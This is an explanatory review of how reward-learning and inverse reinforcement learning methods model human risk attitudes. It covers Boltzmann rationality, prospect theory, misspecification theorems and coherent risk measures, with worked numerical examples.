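# Risk attitudes, prospect theory and cognitive biases in reward inference

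## What does a reward learner assume about how people take risks?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program works out what a person wants from their behaviour, such as a demonstration of a task, a choice between two options, or a rating. The program estimates a reward, which is a number for each outcome that is higher the more the person wants that outcome. When the evidence is observed behaviour, researchers call the problem inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward and produces behaviour.

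We can't tell what someone wants from their behaviour alone. A driver who brakes at a yellow light may dread the fine, or may overestimate the chance that the light turns red. To infer wants from behaviour, a reward learner needs an observation model, which is an assumed probability of each action given the person's reward. The usual observation models assume that people choose the action with the best average outcome, apart from random mistakes. Experiments on choice under risk since the 1950s show that people systematically depart from this assumption. For instance, they turn down gambles with good odds, and they feel a loss more than an equal gain. Several research groups have tried to build these patterns into the observation model so that the learner does not mistake a person's way of handling risk for something the person wants.

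### From choices to reward

The program starts with a prior, its degree of belief in each candidate reward before any evidence comes in. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior by the probability that the observation model gives to the choice the person made:

P(reward | choice) ∝ P(choice | reward) × P(reward)

Rescaling the result to add up to one gives the posterior, which is the updated belief in each candidate. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) credits this Bayesian form of IRL to Ramachandran and Amir, who published it in 2007. There are usually far too many candidate rewards to list, so their method draws samples from the posterior.

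Everything the program learns passes through the middle term. The standard choice for it is the Boltzmann model, also known as noisy rationality. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it like this, for a person who picks option c from a set of options:

P(c | r) = exp(β × E[r | c]) / Σ exp(β × E[r | c′])

The sum in the denominator runs over all the options c′. E[r | c] is the expected reward of option c, which is the average reward of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the option with the higher expected reward. At β = 0 the person chooses at random. In the limit of infinite β the person always picks the option with the highest expected reward, so each choice rules out any reward that would give another option a higher expected reward.

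Suppose the program initially assigns equal probability to someone valuing A one unit above B and to their valuing B one unit above A. It then observes the person pick A three times. With β = 1, the posterior probability that the person prefers A rises to 95 per cent. With β = 0.1, the same three choices raise it only to 57 per cent, because a person that erratic would often pick the worse option.

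The formula covers a wide range of evidence, including comparisons, where the set holds the two options shown, and demonstrations, where it implicitly holds every course of action the person could have taken. For pairs the formula is the Bradley-Terry model, and for larger sets economists call it the multinomial logit, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. It is popular partly because it is convenient, but it also has a theoretical justification. Jeon and colleagues derive it for a person whose choices fall short of the best reward by some fixed amount on average. Of all the choice patterns that fit this description, the Boltzmann one has maximum entropy, meaning that it adds the fewest further assumptions. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites another derivation, in which a person starts out indifferent among actions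 and can put only limited effort into finding out which are good.

Both derivations describe a person who tries to maximise expected reward but fails. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) explicitly states that the model captures an inability to optimise the true reward. The model remains the default, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces it as the standard one.

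### What the average leaves out

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a choice between $100 for sure and a gamble that pays $130 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. Its expected value is 0.8 × 130 = $104, so a risk-neutral person, who judges an uncertain option by its expected value alone, takes the gamble. Kwon and colleagues report that people tend to take the $100.

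If reward is measured in dollars, the Boltzmann model cannot explain a tendency to choose a sure sum over a gamble with a higher expected value, because it allows for random errors but not systematic ones. Setting β close to zero makes the sure sum nearly as likely as the gamble, but no value of β makes the option with the lower expected reward more likely.

The textbook repair is expected utility. Before averaging, the theory passes each outcome through a utility function u, which gives the worth of the outcome to the person:

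expected utility = Σ p × u(x)

If u flattens as x grows, so that the second hundred dollars adds less utility than the first, the person is risk-averse and prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same expected value. A gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount the person finds equally good, expresses this preference in dollars. If u is the square root of x, the gamble above has an expected utility of 0.8 × √130 ≈ 9.12, so its certainty equivalent is about $83. This person therefore prefers the sure $100 to the gamble, and would prefer even a sure $84.

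A reward learner can represent risk aversion without changing the Boltzmann formula, because the reward it infers need not be proportional to money. In a one-off choice, a reward that flattens as the amount of money grows acts as a utility function. The formula still assumes that people value a gamble by averaging the rewards of its outcomes, weighted by their true probabilities. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, describe this as the assumption behind most existing methods that learn rewards from human preferences.

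When behaviour unfolds in steps, IRL normally sums the rewards of the steps and takes the expectation of the sum. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, imagine someone who must choose between a safe €50 and a gamble on €150 or nothing. They expect most people to gamble if they already have €1,000 from an earlier step, and to play safe if they have earned nothing. The usual models can't represent this dependence on past earnings. Lazzati and Metelli therefore use the reward only to describe the task and apply a separate utility function to the total reward. The person is risk-neutral if this function is a straight line, risk-averse if it flattens, and risk-seeking if it steepens.

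### Choices that no utility function fits

A single cautious choice is not evidence against expected utility theory, because some utility function can explain it. The evidence that the theory fails to describe how people choose comes from pairs of choices that no single utility function can explain.

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known pair in 1953. In the first choice, people can have $1 million for certain, or a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. In the second, they choose between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Many take the certain million in the first and the chance of $5 million in the second. But the second choice is the first with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from both options. Preferring the certain million implies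 that 0.11 × u($1m) exceeds 0.10 × u($5m) + 0.01 × u(0), and the second preference implies the reverse.

The contradiction also appears when payoffs depend on real events. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave 156 money managers at a workshop a similar pair of choices, with payoffs of up to $75,000 that depended on the next day's movement of the Dow Jones index. The contradictory combination was chosen by 53 per cent of them.

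Daniel Ellsberg's example involves unknown probabilities. In Econport's version, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion, and correctly betting on the colour of a ball drawn from it pays $100. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but many of the same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the opposite. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) concluded that no set of probabilities would make these choices consistent with maximising expected utility. Yet he found the behaviour deliberate and orderly, because people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates suggest.

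Because these departures are regular, a reward learner can include them in its observation model. Random errors can only make the evidence noisier.

### Cumulative prospect theory

When researchers model departures from expected utility, they most often use cumulative prospect theory (CPT), Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 revision of their 1979 prospect theory. CPT changes both the input to the utility function u and the factor that multiplies u in the expected-utility sum.

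A person first fixes a reference point, often the status quo, and sees each outcome as a gain or a loss against it. The value function then turns a change x into a subjective value:

v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses (x < 0)

When α is below 1, each additional dollar gained or lost matters less the further it is from the reference point. The factor λ measures loss aversion, with a loss weighing λ times as much as an equal gain.

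The weighting function replaces a stated probability p with a weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

At γ = 1 the weight equals the probability. When γ is below 1, small probabilities get too much weight, and moderate and large ones get too little. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that γ has to exceed 0.279, because otherwise a higher probability can get a lower weight. Tversky and Kahneman fitted γ separately for gains and losses.

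Weighting each outcome's probability separately would lead to absurdities, such as preferring a gamble that is plainly worse than its rival. CPT avoids this by weighting cumulative probabilities. For a gain, the decision weight is w(probability of doing at least this well) minus w(probability of doing strictly better). For a loss, it is w(probability of doing at least this badly) minus w(probability of doing strictly worse). The CPT value of an option is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by its decision weight.

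Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the rule with a die roll x. You win $x if x is even and lose $x if it is odd. The best outcome, $6, gets the weight w(1/6). The next, $4, gets w(1/3) − w(1/6), and $2 gets w(1/2) − w(1/3). With the estimates below, these weights are 0.24, 0.10 and 0.08, although each face has a probability of 0.17. The most extreme loss also gets the largest weight among the losses. The game has an expected value of 50 cents but a CPT value of about −1.4, so the theory predicts that people will refuse to play.

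The estimates come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each sat through three one-hour sessions. A computer showed them a gamble beside a list of sure amounts, and from the amounts they accepted and rejected Tversky and Kahneman worked out certainty equivalents. The median parameters were α = 0.88 for both gains and losses, λ = 2.25, and γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The raw answers give a better feel for the pattern:

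| Gamble | Expected value | Median certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance to win $100 | $5 | $14 |
| 95% chance to win $100 | $95 | $78 |
| 5% chance to lose $100 | −$5 | −$8 |
| 95% chance to lose $100 | −$95 | −$84 |

The students were risk-seeking for long-shot gains and likely losses, and risk-averse for likely gains and unlikely losses. Twenty-two of the 25 showed all four tendencies. In bets with even chances of winning and losing, they wanted the possible gain to be about twice the possible loss, for example $202 to offset $100.

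These estimates have long been used, though they are medians from only 25 people, and how well they apply to other people and settings is disputed. Individual answers were also noisy. When the same student valued the same gamble in different sessions, the two answers correlated at only 0.55 on average. Tversky and Kahneman thought the formula unlikely to be accurate in detail, and the Allais choices support that view. The weighting function is steepest near certainty, as those choices require. Moving from 0.99 to 1 changes the weight by 0.09, while moving from 0.10 to 0.11 changes it by less than 0.01. But with the median estimates, the gamble in Allais's first choice still has 1.49 times the value of the certain $1 million, because the high value the formula gives to $5 million outweighs the effect of certainty.

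The effect of γ also depends on the formula. Tung and colleagues use a different weighting curve, exp(−(−ln p)^γ), but take γ = 0.61 from the 1992 paper. With that value, their curve gives a probability of 0.8 a weight of 0.67, while the original curve gives it a weight of 0.61.

### The sure $100, worked through

With the median estimates, the sure $100 has a value of 100^0.88 ≈ 57.5. For the gamble, v(130) = 130^0.88 ≈ 72.5 and w(0.8) ≈ 0.607. The chance of winning nothing contributes zero, so the gamble's value is the product of these two numbers, about 44.0. CPT therefore predicts that people will choose the sure $100, because the gamble's certainty equivalent is only about $74.

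To turn this into an observation model, Kwon and colleagues keep the Boltzmann formula but replace the expected reward with the CPT value. People still make random errors, but their most likely choice is now the option with the highest CPT value. With β = 0.1, the version based on expected dollars gives the sure $100 a 40 per cent probability of being chosen, while the CPT version gives it 79 per cent.

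The calculation took zero as the reference point. A different reference point can reverse the predicted choice, even when the payoffs stay the same. If the person had already counted on getting $130, the sure $100 would feel like a certain loss of $30, with a value of −44.9. The gamble would offer an 80 per cent chance of no loss and a 20 per cent chance of falling $130 short, with a value of −41.9, so CPT would now predict that the person takes the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman had no formal theory of how people frame a choice, so whoever builds the learner must assume a reference point or try to estimate one.

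CPT also leaves out biases that have nothing to do with gambles. Anchoring occurs when a number or example seen earlier pulls a later judgement toward it. Overconfidence is trusting one's judgement more than its accuracy warrants. Both can distort a rating even when the outcome is certain, so they need their own observation models.

### Predicting a choice and finding out what someone wants

A model of biased choice can be used to predict what people will do, or inverted to infer the reward behind their choices. Kwon and colleagues want a self-driving car to predict whether an oncoming driver will run a yellow light, and for that purpose the driver's underlying preferences hardly matter.

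*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), which proposes an alternative to the Boltzmann model for people who err systematically, argues that a model unable to explain behaviour when the reward is known cannot recover the right reward when it is unknown. That seems correct. The paper also suggests that the new model's better predictions should improve reward learning, but leaves testing this to future work. This second claim is much less secure, because a program could predict choices very well from past choices alone, without representing any reward, and we could not learn from it what the person wants.

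Even a model that contains a reward can predict choices well but get their causes wrong. The square-root utility and CPT both predict that people take the $100. Under the first, they take it because extra money is worth less and less to them, and under the second, largely because they give too little weight to an 80 per cent chance. Whether choices can ever distinguish such explanations is a separate, hard problem. If they could, someone would still have to decide which parts of the fitted model represent what the person wants. Tversky and Kahneman did not attempt this; they offered CPT as "a descriptive, not a normative, theory".

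With the 1992 estimates, that decision changes which option an assistant recommends. Suppose the assistant treats the curve of the value function as part of what the person wants and the probability weighting as a mistake. It keeps v but uses the true probability, so the gamble is worth 0.8 × 72.5 ≈ 58.0 and the sure sum 57.5. The assistant would recommend the gamble, even though it would predict that the person takes the $100.

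## What goes wrong when a bias is ignored or modelled wrongly?

Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between the sure $100 and the gamble on $130, which has an expected value of $104, and takes the sure sum 75 per cent of the time. A risk-neutral Boltzmann model cannot reproduce this with any β. If the learner can adjust only β, the best fit is β = 0, under which the choices are random and uninformative.

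Most reward learners can adjust more than β, because the reward usually depends on several features of each option. Say the sure $100 comes in cash, while the gamble pays out through a phone app. With β = 0.1 per dollar, the model fits the 75 per cent exactly if using the app costs the person c dollars, where

0.1 × (100 − (104 − c)) = ln(0.75 / 0.25)

This gives c ≈ 15. The learner has mistaken caution about the gamble for a $15 dislike of the app, and more observations of the same choice will only make it more confident in this estimate.

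The mistake does harm when the learner has to predict a different choice. For example, the person might be offered $100 in cash or $110 through the app, both for certain. At this β, someone who doesn't mind the app would take the $110 about 73 per cent of the time. But the learner estimates that the $110 is worth only $95 to the person, so it predicts that they will take it 38 per cent of the time. An assistant that relied on this estimate would steer the person towards the smaller sum.

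If the learner's data had also included sure sums paid through the app, those payments would have been evidence against the $15 cost. A risk-neutral model then could not have fit the caution well. The CPT version predicts the caution without any hidden cost.

### Simulated people with known biases

Such mistakes are hard to measure on real people because nobody knows the reward the learner should have recovered. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) therefore simulated people whose rewards and biases they had chosen.

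They started from the Bellman update, the standard calculation for planning over several steps. For each action, it averages over the possible next situations, adding the immediate reward to the value of the situation that follows. It then keeps the figure for the best action. A discount factor below one shrinks the value of later rewards. Repeating the update until the numbers settle gives the rational plan. Chan and colleagues changed one part of the update at a time, which gave them eight biased planners:

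| Simulated bias | Change to the update |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | Better actions are more likely, but not certain |
| Illusion of control | Each probability is raised to the power n and rescaled; with n above 1, likely outcomes seem more certain than they are |
| Optimism or pessimism | Good outcomes, or bad ones, get extra probability |
| Prospect bias | A gain r counts as log(1 + r), and an equal loss as −c times that |
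| Extremal | The best single moment of a plan counts, in place of the sum |
| Myopic discounting | The discount factor is too low |
| Short horizon | The planner looks only h steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Value falls steeply over the near future and slowly after that |

The prospect bias captures utility curvature and loss aversion, with the reference point always at a reward of zero. It leaves out probability weighting.

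The first tests used 20 small, randomly generated planning problems with 64 candidate rewards. The learner received up to 30 steps of behaviour and an exact model of the biased planner that produced them. With enough data, every bias except the prospect bias had at least one strength at which the learner recovered the reward better than it did from a rational planner. Optimism did best. The illusion-of-control planner with n = 0.1 came second, although at that setting it has the opposite of the illusion and treats all possible outcomes as almost equally likely. The comparison used the best setting of each bias, and many other settings made inference worse. The result therefore shows that a bias can help inference, but not that biases of the strength found in people do.

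A bias can make a reward easier to infer, because behaviour is informative only if it varies with the reward. In a simulated motorway merge, Chan and colleagues gave a car one of four rewards, which differed in how much weight they put on speed. A planner that looked seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four. The learner's log loss, which is lower when it gives the true reward more probability, was 1.383, compared with 1.386 for guessing evenly among the four. A planner that looked only three steps ahead drove off the road to overtake when the reward put enough weight on speed. The log loss fell to 0.690, about what a learner would get by correctly ruling out two rewards and guessing evenly between the other two.

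Random error can be informative too. A perfect maximiser always picks the better of two options, whether it is better by $5 or by $10. A Boltzmann person with β = 0.1 picks it 62 per cent of the time when the gap is $5 and 73 per cent when it is $10, so a learner given β can infer the gap from how often the person picks the better option. Chan and colleagues prove that in some two-option problems the reward can be fully recovered from a Boltzmann person's choice probabilities, but not at all from a rational person's choices.

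All of this depends on the learner having the right model. When Chan and colleagues made it assume Boltzmann noise for every planner, the loss in accuracy far exceeded the differences between biases. Sometimes the learner did worse than if it had kept its prior, because it had become confident in a wrong reward. In one grid, a short-sighted planner walks to a nearby reward because a more distant one lies beyond its planning horizon. The Boltzmann learner assumes that the planner has considered both, and infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

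A rough model of the bias was often enough to avoid this. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still beat the Boltzmann learner. So did a learner that modelled a short horizon as a low discount factor, or the reverse.

### Does a small error in the model stay small?

Simulations cover only the cases their designers choose. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) looked for a general relation between error in the observation model and error in the inferred reward. They proved one negative result and one positive result.

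The negative theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing a steering angle. For any assumed model and any finite set of observations, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every situation and under every reward, but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the maximum possible for the set of candidate rewards.

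Hong and colleagues illustrate this with someone who follows the Boltzmann model except under one extreme range of rewards. If their reward lies in that range, they are vastly more likely than that model predicts to choose actions in a tiny interval around the one the learner happened to observe. The interval can be so narrow that their behaviour as a whole hardly changes. Yet the observed action is overwhelming evidence for an extreme reward, and a learner that assumes the ordinary Boltzmann model misses this evidence. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely in practice, which seems right because the bias has to fit the particular data the learner collects.

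Their positive theorem says that the expected squared error in the reward is at most 2/c times the average divergence between the person's behaviour and the model. Divergence here is a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions, and the average runs over the situations that the person actually meets. The theorem has two main conditions:

- A single reward must fit the data best.
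- The logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards, at a rate of at least c, as the reward parameters change. This must hold for both the person and the model. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again.

Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the second condition fails. They also show that, for myopia and for false beliefs about the effects of actions, the divergence is at most proportional to the size of the bias. But if the person and the model both have discount factors of about 0.99, the multiplier includes a factor of about 10,000, so the guarantee may be too loose to be useful.

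Hong and colleagues then tested the idea on data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from their play. The players tended not to allow for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled play and treated its behaviour as the true human behaviour. They then mixed this behaviour with near-optimal play in different proportions to get models of increasing accuracy. The error in the inferred position shrank as the model got closer to the human play.

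This result is encouraging, but the test was easy because the reward was a single number and every model lay on a direct path from near-optimal play to the correct answer. A model that accounts for one human bias but not another may not lie on such a path.

### How much misspecification can IRL tolerate?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, required a stronger guarantee, that every reward that fits the data under the assumed model be equivalent to the true one. They assumed unlimited data and a finite number of situations and actions.

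Under these terms, the Boltzmann model leads to the right optimal plans if the person has some chance of taking every action and takes the best actions most often. The guarantee fails if there is even one reward under which the person breaks this rule. The rule allows for a lot of random error, but it excludes the person who usually takes the sure $100, if their reward is the number of dollars they get. If the inferred reward must also rank all the other plans correctly, the only modelling error the Boltzmann model tolerates is a wrong β. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no modelling error.

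These results classify two rewards only as equivalent or different, so they do not show whether a slightly wrong model gives a slightly wrong reward. A nearly correct discount factor is not guaranteed to produce a similar ranking of plans. Skalse and Abate presumed in 2022 that it would, but their next analysis showed otherwise. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, where two rewards rank all plans alike, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. If behaviour changes continuously with the reward, as it does in the Boltzmann model, even a tiny error in the predicted behaviour can produce a distance close to 1.

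Suppose two people are almost indifferent between tea and coffee, one leaning slightly towards tea and the other towards coffee. Both choose each drink about half the time, so a tiny error in the frequencies can make the learner mistake one person's preference for the other's. The distance measure ignores how weak these preferences are.

Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can put the inferred reward at least halfway along the scale. For example, a bonus of 900 for entering some situation and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later cancel exactly when the discount factor is 0.90, so a learner that assumes this factor can't tell from behaviour whether they belong in the reward. If the real factor is 0.91, the penalty counts for 910 and a net penalty of 10 remains. The bonus and penalty can be made large enough for the remainder to outweigh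 everything the person cares about. The same result holds for errors about the probabilities of an action's outcomes. This matters for attitudes to risk because someone with an illusion of control plans with the wrong probabilities.

Hong and colleagues' bounds cover the same two kinds of error but sound far more reassuring, largely because they assume that a single reward fits best, which rules out the cancelling bonuses and penalties. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate this assumption, and that nobody has established when the curvature condition holds. They concede that restricting the candidate rewards might avoid some of their negative results, if the true reward is still among them.

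Chan and colleagues' random problems had just 64 candidates, and Hong and colleagues' lander had one unknown coordinate, which probably helps explain why approximate models did well in both. The worst-case theorems are a strong reason to distrust a very flexible reward function fitted with an approximate model of behaviour, but they don't establish how often a learner with a few well-chosen features will fail.

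### Estimating a bias from behaviour

Since no assumed model of the bias will be exactly right, a learner could try to estimate the bias as well as the reward, but it would need to know something in advance to tell them apart. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 proof that a preference for simple explanations does not separate the two.

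In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) took the reward as known and estimated what drivers fail to notice. In their model, a driver attends to a subset of the objects on the road and plans as if the rest did not exist. Subsets that lead to better driving are more likely, with a penalty for the mental effort of attending to each extra object. The biases are weights that make the driver more or less likely to notice a given kind of object, such as ice. They chose the weights that make the observed driving most probable.

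Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers on a small grid. They recovered the weights for ice and traffic cones well but had more trouble with the weight for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers have a strong reason to notice one whatever their bias, so the bias has little effect on their behaviour.

They also ran standard IRL on the driving of a simulated person who tends to overlook ice, and let it add a reward for driving on ice. This is the same error as the $15 app cost, except that the invented preference is a liking rather than a dislike. The fitted reward didn't even reproduce the behaviour well. The simulated person had crossed two ice patches about equally often, while the fitted driver crossed one, largely avoided the other and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

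The method also recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes from Waymo, the self-driving car company, using the equivalent of 12 minutes of driving per driver. However, all the drivers whose biases it estimated were simulated and followed the same model of attention that the method assumed.

People may not follow that model closely. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, reanalysed the maze experiments that had supported it. They proposed that people notice obstacles one by one as they imagine moving along a path, rather than selecting the useful ones by comparing whole plans. In two experiments where people had to uncover obstacles with a mouse, this account's predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the older model. The two accounts performed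 almost equally well on a memory test. Nobody has yet shown how much this difference would distort Banerjee and colleagues' estimates of people's biases.

A review of work from 2012 to 2024 on learning from human preferences found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on anyone but themselves, according to *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026).

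One of the newest tests to use human behaviour is *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), which studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated motorway. Its method fits one reward per task but lets the planning depth vary with the situation. On episodes kept out of the training data, it correctly predicted 64.7 per cent of the pedestrians' actions, compared to 54.9 per cent for a standard method that assumes people plan over the whole future. For the drivers, the figure rose from 62.9 to 71.8 per cent. Yet the reward it learned was consistent with the one from the standard method, so the experiment gives little reason to think that the better model of planning changed the conclusion about what people wanted.

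## How can a person's attitude to worst cases be inferred from their actions?

A driver who stays well back from an erratic car may dislike being close to any car, or may give a lot of weight to the chance that this one will brake. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017) tried to infer that weight from behaviour. They assumed only that a person's way of judging risk obeys four axioms and used the person's actions to work out the rest, whereas Chan and colleagues' simulated learner had to know the type of bias in advance. Their method uses costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, so people prefer lower numbers.

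### Averaging over the worst cases

Suppose the car ahead will keep its speed, accelerate, brake or change lanes, with probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. At the driver's present distance, these events would cost the driver 1, 1, 10 and 4. The expected cost is

0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 4.0

A cautious driver might consider only the worst 40 per cent of cases, which here are the braking and the lane change. Their average cost is

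(0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 4) / 0.4 = 8.5

This number is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at the 40 per cent level. At the 100 per cent level, CVaR equals the expected cost, and as the level falls towards zero, it approaches the cost of the worst event, which is 10. CVaR can also explain why someone would choose a sure $100 over an 80 per cent chance of $130. If they average over the worst 80 per cent of cases, they value the gamble at 0.75 × $130 = $97.50, so they take the $100.

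CVaR belongs to a larger family, the coherent risk measures. A risk measure ρ turns an uncertain cost Z into a single number. It is coherent if it satisfies these axioms:

- Monotonicity: if Z costs no more than Z′ whatever happens, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′).
- Translation invariance: a sure extra cost a simply adds a, so ρ(Z + a) = ρ(Z) + a.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every cost by the same number k ≥ 0 multiplies the risk by k, so ρ(kZ) = kρ(Z).
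- Subadditivity: two risks together are never worse than the sum of the two taken separately, so ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′). Diversifying therefore can't hurt.

Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, an extended version of the same work, credit the axioms to Artzner and colleagues, who proposed them in 1999 as conditions for rational risk assessment. The method depends on a theorem from the same source. If the number of possible events is finite, every coherent risk measure has the form

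ρ(Z) = max Σ q(i) × Z(i), with the maximum taken over all q in P

A person with a coherent attitude to risk acts as if any of the probability distributions in a set P, known as the risk envelope, could be correct, and prepares for the worst of them. To infer the attitude, the learner has to find P.

For CVaR at the 40 per cent level, P contains every distribution that gives no event more than 1/0.4 = 2.5 times its real probability. In the driving example, the limits are 0.75 for each of the first three events and 0.25 for the lane change. The distribution in P with the highest expected cost puts 0.75 on braking and 0.25 on the lane change, which gives 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5 again. The driver would be risk-neutral if P contained only the real probabilities, and would plan for the single worst event if P contained every distribution.

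The same device also works for unknown probabilities. In Ellsberg's urn, a third of the balls are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Suppose someone's envelope lets the share of black balls range from 30 to 37 per cent. They value a $100 bet on black at its worst case, $30, which is less than the $33 they expect from red. They value a $100 bet on "red or yellow" at $63, which is less than the $67 they expect from "black or yellow". This small amount of doubt is enough to make them choose red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", the two choices that puzzled expected-utility theorists.

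### What the axioms rule out

Translation invariance means that adding a sure sum to every outcome never changes a choice. This rules out the behavior of Lazzati and Metelli's gambler, who risks a safe €50 only after earning €1,000. It also rules out any effect of reference points on choices. Someone who had counted on getting $130 sees the same payoffs as anyone else, shifted down by $130, so their choice can't reverse as prospect theory predicts.

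Positive homogeneity excludes attitudes that change with the size of the stakes, so someone who turns down a gamble for a few dollars must also turn it down when every amount is a thousand times larger. Singh and colleagues prefer this restriction, citing a 2000 theorem by Rabin. The theorem implies that under expected utility, even slight caution about moderate costs leads to unrealistically strong caution about large ones.

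Subadditivity conflicts with some of the best-known data. Tversky and Kahneman's median student found a 95 per cent chance of losing $100 as bad as a sure loss of $84, and a 5 per cent chance as bad as a sure loss of $8. If the two gambles depend on opposite results of the same draw, someone who holds both is certain to lose $100. Subadditivity implies that this is no worse than losing $84 + $8 = $92, so no envelope fits both answers. The axioms make sense as advice to a risk manager, but people don't necessarily follow them. Singh and colleagues do cite some evidence that people follow them, from a 2010 experiment by Hey and colleagues in which a similar model with a more restricted set of distributions outperformed several rivals on one-off decisions.

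Coherent risk measures can also express optimism, although people usually describe the family as running from risk-neutral to worst-case. That description is right if the envelope contains the real probabilities, because the maximum expected cost over the envelope is then at least the real expected cost, but the axioms don't require it to contain them. A driver convinced that the car ahead rarely brakes might have an envelope with just one distribution (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1). They would put the cost at 2.2, below the real expected cost of 4.0.

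This is optimism about a particular event. Subadditivity still rules out a general love of gambling. Suppose someone is glad to bet $10 on heads at even odds and equally glad to bet $10 on tails. Subadditivity would require the two bets together to count as a gain, but they always cancel, so together they are worth nothing.

### Cutting the envelope down

The learner begins with an envelope that contains every possible distribution, and each observed action removes some of them. In a small example with known costs, the car ahead either brakes or keeps going, and the driver chooses how many metres u to leave beyond the minimum distance. The cost is u² if the car ahead keeps going and (10 − u)² if it brakes. If braking has probability q, the best choice of u is 10q. At short distances braking has the higher cost, so the driver plans with the highest q in their envelope.

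Say the driver leaves 3 metres. The learner then reasons as follows:

1. At the best distance, a small change in u can't reduce the cost the driver is planning for, so the slope must be zero. This gives (1 − q) × 2u − q × 2(10 − u) = 0, and with u = 3 the solution is q = 0.3.
2. With that probability, leaving 3 metres has an expected cost of 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 49 = 21.
3. No distribution in the envelope can give this action a higher expected cost, or the driver would have planned for that distribution instead. So 9(1 − q) + 49q ≤ 21, which means that q is at most 0.3.

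The learner can infer nothing about the lowest q in the envelope from the action. To find it, the learner needs a situation in which the driver is worse off if the car ahead keeps going. Suppose the driver would then lose sight of that car at a junction and incur an extra penalty of 100. The driver would now plan with the lowest q, and a distance of half a metre would show that this q is at least 0.05.

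With more than two events, many distributions can satisfy the condition in the first step. Majumdar and colleagues find the one with the highest expected cost using a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum under linear constraints. Some worst-case distribution in the driver's own envelope also satisfies the condition, so this maximum can't be lower than the cost the driver planned for. The learner can therefore discard every distribution that gives the action an expected cost above this maximum. The remaining distributions lie in a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary, and the estimated envelope is the region shared by the half-spaces from all the observed actions. If a control is at its limit, such as a pedal pressed to the floor, the slope doesn't have to be zero, as long as the driver would not gain by easing off.

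The estimate contains the true envelope as long as every action was exactly optimal. If an action was suboptimal, the algorithm may remove part of the true envelope, and it never restores what it removes.

Singh and colleagues proved that the method's predictions of the person's actions become exact if the costs are known and curve upwards in the person's controls, and the demonstrations eventually cover the whole range of situations. Even then, the learner may not find the right envelope. In a simulation with three possible events, the prediction error had dropped sharply after ten demonstrations, and the estimated envelope was close to the true one after about 20.

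### When the costs are unknown too

Usually the learner doesn't know the costs either. The method then treats the cost as a weighted sum of features, such as distance and relative speed. Multiplying every cost by the same positive number doesn't change which choice is best, so the learner can assume that the weights add up to one. But the optimality conditions now multiply unknown probabilities by unknown weights, which a linear program can't handle.

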